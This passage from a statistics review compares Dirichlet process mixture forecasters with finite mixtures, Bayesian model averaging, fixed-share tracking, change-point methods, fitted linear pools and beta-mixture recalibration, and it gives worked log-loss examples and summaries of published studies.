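These studies all score forecasts in time order, but none updates a posterior with little computation as data arrive. Jensen and Maheu reran MCMC for every day's forecast, which took up to six minutes for the DP mixture, and spread the work over 25 to 30 processors. Maheu and Yang used 25,000 sweeps for each forecast, or about 76 million per model over 3,043 weeks. Li and colleagues and Li and Maheu also refitted every model at every step. Li and Yang do not say how often they refitted, but their formula averages over a posterior based on all the data up to each month, which implies monthly refitting.

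The results therefore describe forecasts close to the exact ones. A particle filter or a single-pass method would add approximation error, and even a small error could erase the DP mixture's advantage over Student-t errors, which is only about 0.001 nats per day on the exchange rate and on oil.

Maheu co-wrote four of the five studies, and two of his co-authors wrote the fifth. Each paper introduced a model and found that it, or a variant of it, forecast best. This calls for some caution about the infinite hidden Markov results, because authors tend to set up their own model more carefully than its rivals. The comparison between the DP mixture and Student-t errors is less affected, since both were benchmarks in the later papers.

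Evidence from outside the group comes from panel data. Liu (2020), in *Density Forecasts in Panel Data Models*, forecast the performance of young firms, each with only a few years of records. One firm's history is too short to reveal its underlying skill, so the method learns the distribution of skill across all the firms and uses it as the prior for each. In simulations, modelling that distribution with a DP mixture gave density forecasts with better log scores than parametric priors did. The flexible method also did better on data from real firms. Liu ranks the nonparametric prior as the most important of three reasons for the improvement, ahead of letting the size of the shocks differ between firms.

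Liu also proves that, as the number of firms grows, the forecasts approach those of someone who knows the true distribution of skill. Liu's mixture describes differences between firms, whose order carries no information, so exchangeability is a natural assumption. Liu finds the gain in a single forecast after one fit to the whole panel and does not test updating from year to year.

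## How does it compare with finite mixtures and weighted pools of forecasters?

Finite mixtures, weighted pools and DP mixtures all forecast with a weighted average of densities. In a finite mixture, the densities are components of a single model, and the weights estimate how often each component produces an observation. In a pool, each density comes from a complete forecaster that updates in its own way and may itself be a DP mixture.

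### Fixing the number of components

In a finite mixture, the forecaster chooses the number of components, K, in advance. Suppose the K weights have a Dirichlet prior with all parameters equal to α/K, and each component's centre is drawn from G₀. This is the prior in Kingman's derivation of the restaurant process, with a kernel attached to each category, so the DP mixture is the limit of the finite mixtures as K grows. For finite K, all the empty components share the new-cluster curve, which has weight α(1 − c/K)/(α + n) when c components have members.

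A moderate K comes close to the limit. In the running example, with α = 1, the first observation is 0 and the second is 4.

| Number of components K | Weight on the new-cluster curve | Density at 4 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.017 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.028 | 3.58 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.030 | 3.50 |
| DP mixture | 0.5 | 0.030 | 3.49 |

The choice between a finite mixture and a DP mixture matters even less over a longer record, provided K is large enough. Suppose 1,000 observations fall into three well-separated groups of 500, 300 and 200. With α = 1 and K = 20, the finite mixture's total log loss from assigning the observations to groups is 0.8 nats lower than the DP mixture's. With K = 3 it is 4.6 nats lower, so knowing the exact number of groups lowers the loss by about 0.005 nats per observation.

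More data cannot make up for too few components in a finite mixture. If the three groups are equally common and centred at 0, 5 and 10, with a kernel variance of 1, even the best two-component mixture scores about 1.4 nats worse per observation than the true density.

The α/K scaling is essential when K is larger than needed. If each of the 20 components has a Dirichlet parameter of 1 instead of 1/20, the prior favors using all of them, and the same division into three groups carries a penalty 66 nats larger than under the DP mixture. The forecaster can reduce this penalty by splitting the groups among spare components, but the small parameter avoids the problem.

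A finite mixture with a fixed number of components K forecasts as well as a DP mixture when K is well above the number of groups the data will show and the Dirichlet parameters are small. Alejandre and colleagues relied on this when they capped two of their three DP algorithms at 20 curves. The cap becomes too low if new groups keep appearing. With α = 5, the expected number of clusters under the DP is 38.5 after 10,000 observations, so 20 components no longer approximate it.

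Fixing the number of components K doesn't make exact updating feasible, since there are still 524,288 ways to divide 20 observations into at most two clusters. It also doesn't help when the source changes, because a finite mixture, like the DP mixture, treats the data as exchangeable. On the earlier stream of 1,000 observations from regime A followed by 100 from regime B, a mixture with K = 2 has an excess log loss of about 338 nats, compared with 343 for the DP mixture.

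### Averaging whole forecasters

Suppose M forecasters each issue a density at every step. Bayesian model averaging gives each forecaster a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so the weight of forecaster i is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is its cumulative log loss. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the M densities.

With equal prior weights, the joint density that the combination gives to all the data is the plain average of e^(−L₁), …, e^(−L_M). An average cannot exceed its largest term, and it is at least 1/M of that term. Taking logarithms gives

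L_best ≤ L_combined ≤ L_best + ln M.

The regret against the best of the M forecasters is therefore at most ln M for any data. The ln n bound for a DP mixture against a single curve has the same proof, with the one-cluster partition replacing the best forecaster and its prior weight of 1/n replacing 1/M.

The scoring example had two fixed forecasts, normal curves with standard deviations 1 and 2, and the outcomes 0.5 and 3. The forecasts' total losses were 6.46 and 4.38 nats. The average starts with equal weights, has a total loss of 4.96 nats and ends with 89% of the weight on the wide curve. Its regret is 0.58 nats, which is below ln 2, or 0.69.

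Hedging between a DP mixture and a simpler model loses little accuracy. In a volatility model tested on five economic series, the DP mixture scored between 0.8 nats worse and 19.7 nats better than Student-t errors. A Bayesian average of the two would have scored within 0.69 nats of the better one on every series. Both forecasters have to run in full, so the average takes roughly the sum of their computing times.

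The left-hand inequality is a limitation because it means Bayesian averaging can never beat its best member over the whole record, even when a combination would. Suppose 90% of observations come from N(0, 1) and 10% from N(5, 1), in random order, and one forecaster always issues N(0, 1) while the other always issues N(5, 1). The second forecaster soon falls far behind, and the average settles on N(0, 1). Its loss then exceeds that of the true density by about 0.9 nats per observation. *Local Prediction Pools* (2021) cites Berk's work on misspecified models for the general result that the weights eventually concentrate on one model even when none of them is true.

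Averaging also adapts slowly when the source changes. After 1,000 observations from A, a forecaster that always issues N(5, 1) is about 12,500 nats behind one that always issues N(0, 1). When the source switches to B, the N(5, 1) forecaster gains 12.5 nats per observation, so it needs about 1,000 observations to catch up. Over the first 100, the average loses about 1,250 nats relative to N(5, 1), far more than the DP mixture does. The ln M bound still holds because it is relative to the best single member over the whole stream, and neither member did well on all of it.

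### Tracking the best forecaster

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published a remedy, the fixed-share rule, in 1998. After each Bayesian update, every forecaster gives up a small fraction s of its weight, which the others divide equally:

new weight of i = (1 − s) × wᵢ + s × (1 − wᵢ)/(M − 1).

No forecaster's weight can then fall far below s/(M − 1). In the A-to-B stream with s = 0.001, N(5, 1) has a weight of about 0.001 when the switch comes. If the first value from B is 5, N(5, 1) gives it a density about 268,000 times higher than N(0, 1) does, so the weight of N(5, 1) rises to 0.996, or 0.995 after sharing.

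The rule is Bayesian averaging over sequences of forecasters, in which each step changes forecaster with probability s. It is the update of a hidden Markov model whose states are the M forecasters. The regret against any particular sequence is therefore at most minus the log of that sequence's prior probability. For a sequence with S changes in n steps, this is

ln M + S ln(M − 1) − S ln s − (n − 1 − S) ln(1 − s).

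For the 1,100 observations, with two forecasters and one change, the bound is 8.7 nats at s = 0.001 and 16.3 at s = 0.01. If A came back, the loss would increase by another 6.9 nats at s = 0.001. The DP mixture's cluster for A would still hold most of the weight, but the mixture would have the advantage in that case only if B had lasted a short time.

Fixed share does this well because one of its forecasters already has B's curve. If none of them describes a new regime, the rule can only pick the least bad one. The infinite hidden Markov model loses more when B first appears, about 14 nats over 100 observations, but it learns B's curve from the data.

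### Averaging over when the source changed

Another approach uses one kind of model and averages over the time at which it last restarted. A forecaster who knows that the 1,100 observations contain exactly one switch, but not where, can run 1,100 copies of a normal model with unknown mean, each discarding its past data at a different step, and average them with equal prior weights. One copy restarts at the switch, so the average's regret against that copy is at most ln 1,100, or 7.0 nats, whereas the DP mixture loses hundreds of nats.

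In 2007, Ryan Adams and David MacKay described an online version that allows any number of changes. The forecaster keeps a probability for each possible run length, the number of observations since the last change, and assumes that a change happens before each observation with probability h. When a value arrives, the forecaster

1. computes the density each run length gives to the value, using only the data from that run;
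2. computes the density of the value under the prior, for the possibility that a new run has just begun;
3. multiplies the run lengths' probabilities by (1 − h) and their densities, and the restart by h and its density;
4. rescales the results to sum to one.

In the running example with h = 0.001, a first value of 5 after 1,000 observations from A has density 0.0000015 under the long run and 0.036 under a restart, so the probability of a restart rises from 0.001 to about 0.96.

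The linear blend for forgetting is the same method with h = 1 − λ and a DP model inside each run. It also has to track a growing list of possible restart times and keeps no memory of old regimes. If A returned, the forecaster would lose 6.9 nats recognising the change and about 3 more relearning A's mean over the next 100 observations. The loss would be larger if it had to relearn a complicated density.

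The table gives the excess log loss on the whole stream, relative to a forecaster with the same curves or prior who is told when the switch comes.

| Forecaster | What the user must supply | Excess loss, nats |
|---|---|---|
| DP mixture, α = 1 | Kernel, base distribution, α | 343 |
| Finite mixture, K = 2 | The same, and the number of components | 338 |
| Bayesian average of two fixed curves | Both regimes' curves | about 1,250 |
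| Fixed share, s = 0.001 | Both curves and a rate of switching | at most 8.7 |
| Average over the time of one switch | Kernel, prior, stream length, and the fact of a single switch | at most 7.0 |
| Change-point method, h = 0.001 | Kernel, prior and a rate of change | at most 8.0 |

The rate h does not need to be accurate. Even with h ten times too high, the change-point bound is 15.6 nats, a small fraction of the DP mixture's loss. If the same values arrived in random order, only the DP mixture and the finite mixture would do well.

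### Pools fitted to their own score

A linear pool also forecasts with a weighted average of densities, w₁f₁(x) + … + w_M f_M(x), but a forecaster's weight need not be the probability that the forecaster is right. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Hall and Mitchell proposed in 2007 to choose the weights that bring the pool closest to the unknown true density in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice, this means choosing the weights that would have given the pool the lowest log loss on past data.

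On the 90/10 example, the optimal weights approach 0.9 and 0.1, and the pool matches the true density. Alone, the forecaster that always issues N(5, 1) is about 10 nats worse per observation than its rival, yet including it lowers the pool's loss by 0.9 nats. The economics survey reports Geweke and Amisano's 2011 finding that clearly inferior models can substantially improve a pool, and that a model's weight does not measure its contribution to the score. *Local Prediction Pools* adds that optimal pools typically keep several models in large samples, where Bayesian averaging would keep one.

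The optimal weights have no simple formula, but an iterative one works. With two forecasters, let aₜ and bₜ be the densities they gave to outcome t. Starting from any w strictly between 0 and 1, replace it by the average over the past of

w aₜ / (w aₜ + (1 − w) bₜ),

and repeat until it settles. Each term is the probability that outcome t came from the first forecaster, so the pool is a finite mixture whose kernels are the forecasters' own densities. The forecaster must store only two numbers per past step. A Bayesian version puts a Dirichlet prior on the weights, and learning them adds about (M − 1)/2 × ln n nats, or 3.5 nats for two forecasters over 1,000 observations.

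Fixed weights still don't account for the order of the values. If the 10% of values from N(5, 1) came in long runs, the pool would predict them poorly throughout each run. *Local Prediction Pools* lets the weights depend on variables thought to affect each forecaster's accuracy, which may include time. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) instead follows Billio and colleagues (2013) in treating the weights as a hidden process that changes from step to step.

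Johnson and West (2018), in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, ask when a Bayesian should pool forecasts. They treat each forecaster's density as information for a decision maker. The decision maker first chooses a rule for forecasting the outcome when each forecaster names a single value, then averages the rule's forecasts over values drawn from the forecasters' densities. The result is the ordinary linear pool if the rule gives each named value a constant weight. If the weight depends on the value, the pool's weights vary with the outcome, as some economists had already proposed on practical grounds.

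In one of Johnson and West's examples, the decision maker expects a forecast like N(0, 1) and distrusts values far from 0. A forecaster who issues N(1, 0.1) receives a weight of 0.30, and one who issues N(2, 0.1) receives 0.08. The remaining weight goes to the decision maker's own baseline density. The scheme can also discount forecasters who tend to agree because they copy one another. But the user has to specify all this, and Johnson and West emphasise that there is no single correct form of the weight function.

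### Dirichlet process priors on the pool itself

In *Infinite Markov pooling of predictive distributions*, Jin, Maheu and Yang (2022) combine pools with Dirichlet processes. Their first method puts a DP prior on the pool's weight vector, which groups periods into clusters that each have their own weights. The second uses a hierarchical DP, as in the infinite hidden Markov model, so that the current weights depend on the previous ones.

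For a plain linear pool, the second step matters more. The pooled density is linear in the weights, so averaging over clusters that occur independently of the past gives another linear pool, with the average weights. Suppose the weights are (0.9, 0.1) in half of the periods and (0.1, 0.9) in the other half. If the periods come in random order, the forecast is a fixed pool with weights (0.5, 0.5). If each set of weights instead carries over to the next period with probability 0.95, and the forecaster knows the first set is current, the forecast uses weights (0.86, 0.14). With two well-separated forecasters, this lowers the expected loss by 0.29 nats per period compared with the equal-weight pool.

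Jin and colleagues report that their pools forecast well in applications to short-term interest rates, asset pricing models and realized covariance matrices, which measure how asset prices move together. As in the volatility studies by two of the same economists, the method's inventors produced the evidence and fit the method with MCMC.

### Recalibrating a pool

A linear pool can also be too wide even when every member is calibrated. Suppose each outcome is a + b + e, where the three terms are independent standard normals. One forecaster sees a and issues N(a, 2), and the other sees b and issues N(b, 2). Both are calibrated. A pool with equal weights has mean (a + b)/2 and an average variance of 2.5, but the outcome's mean squared distance from that mean is only 1.5. The pool's PIT histogram therefore has a hump in the middle.

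Gneiting and Ranjan's correction passes the pool's cumulative distribution function through that of a beta distribution. The new density is the old one times a beta density evaluated at the PIT value u. With both beta parameters equal to 2, this factor is 6u(1 − u), which is 1.5 at the pool's median and 0.29 at its 95th percentile, so the forecast becomes narrower.

One beta curve can correct only simple faults. Bassetti, Casarin and Ravazzolo (2016), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions*, use an infinite mixture of them with a DP prior:

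f(x) = sum over k of vₖ × hₖ(x) × bₖ(Hₖ(x)).

Here vₖ is the weight of component k, hₖ is a linear pool with its own weights, Hₖ is its cumulative distribution function and bₖ is a beta density. The DP mixture describes the forecasters' errors instead of the data. Its components can favour different forecasters in different parts of the range. Beta mixtures can approximate any continuous density between 0 and 1, so the method can in principle correct any smooth error. Bassetti and colleagues prove, under suitable conditions, that the posterior converges to the true density, both for independent data and for data in which each value depends on the previous one.

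In one simulation, the two forecasts were N(−1, 1) and N(2, 1), while the data came from a distribution with three narrow peaks at −2, 0 and 2. A pool of the two forecasts cannot have three peaks, and applying a single beta curve to the pool did not fix this. The infinite mixture produced a calibrated forecast from 1,000 observations.

They also tested it on real data, using 504 daily S&P 500 returns from 2007 and 2008 and 263 daily maximum wind speeds at Frankfurt airport. For the returns, the pool combined a GARCH model with normal errors and one with Student-t errors. For the wind speeds, it combined a truncated normal and an extreme-value distribution. The table gives average scores, where a higher log score and a lower CRPS are better.

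| Forecast | Share returns, log score | Wind speed, log score | Wind speed, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal GARCH or truncated normal | −2.311 | −2.812 | 1.346 |
| Student-t GARCH or extreme-value | −1.650 | −2.904 | 1.802 |
| Linear pool | −1.827 | −2.433 | 1.314 |
| Infinite beta mixture | −1.450 | −1.997 | 0.982 |

The pool is a weak benchmark for the share returns. It started with equal weights and updated them from the models' past log scores, but it finished 89 nats behind the Student-t model alone. A Bayesian average with the same starting weights would have finished at most 0.69 nats behind. The Student-t model is the fairer benchmark, and the beta mixture beat it by 0.20 nats per day, or 101 nats in total.

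That gain is much larger than the roughly 0.001 nats per day from using a DP mixture inside a volatility model. Part of it probably comes from faster adaptation, since the test covers the start of the financial crisis and Bassetti and colleagues refitted the beta mixture on the latest 250 days, while the GARCH models used the latest 1,250. They report that the method also did best over a longer, calmer period, from 1976 to 2002. On the wind speeds, the pool beat both its members, which Bayesian averaging cannot do, and recalibration lowered the CRPS by another 25%. The method needs a new MCMC run for each window, which is practical for daily data.

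### A streaming comparison of point predictions

Clarke and Chanda (2025), in *Online Prediction for Streaming Observational Data*, directly compare a DP predictor with methods built for streams, with a focus on data for which nobody can safely assume a model. Their 12 predictors, some of them variants of the same method, fall into four classes.

- The Shtarkov predictor comes from a game against a set of experts. It uses the joint density that minimises the worst possible regret against the best expert in hindsight. For M experts, that regret is at most ln M, as with Bayesian averaging.
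- The Bayesian predictors use Gaussian process priors, with and without random bias terms, or a DP prior.
- The hash-based predictors keep an approximate histogram in limited memory. Several random functions assign the histogram's many bins to a few counters each, and the smallest matching counter estimates a bin's count. The prediction is the mean or the median of the resulting histogram.
- The conformal predictor asks which next value would look most typical alongside the past ones.

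Clarke and Chanda tested these predictors on six datasets, using the first 10,000 rows of large ones such as Walmart sales and Istanbul shopping-centre purchases. They measured the average absolute error of one-step predictions, then added increasing amounts of noise to the data to see how the error changed. The medians from the hash-based method did best on the Walmart data, while two Gaussian process methods did best on the Istanbul data. In an informal count of top performances over the six datasets, the hash-based median scored 5. Its variant using a small representative sample scored 2, as did each of the three Gaussian process methods. The DP, Shtarkov and conformal predictors scored 0.

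This is little evidence against DP density forecasting, because the study scored point predictions and used a DP with α = 1 and no kernel. That DP predicts the sum of the past n values plus the median of the base distribution, all divided by n + 1. After a few hundred observations, this is practically the running mean. The Shtarkov predictor for normal experts is exactly the running mean, so the two unsurprisingly behaved alike.

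The mean is also the wrong summary for absolute error, which the median minimises. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, predicting the mean gives an expected absolute error of 0.74, and predicting the median gives 0.69. Sales and prices are typically right-skewed too. The median of the same DP forecast would have been almost the same as the hash-based median, the method with the highest count, but without the hash-based method's limit on memory.

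Clarke and Chanda's scoring rule also counted against the DP predictor. They excluded any method whose error stayed flat as they added noise, because they considered it insensitive to the data. The DP predictor's error stayed flat on both datasets they discuss in detail. They describe the DP as arguably the simplest of the nonparametric Bayesian methods and do not recommend discarding it because of these results.
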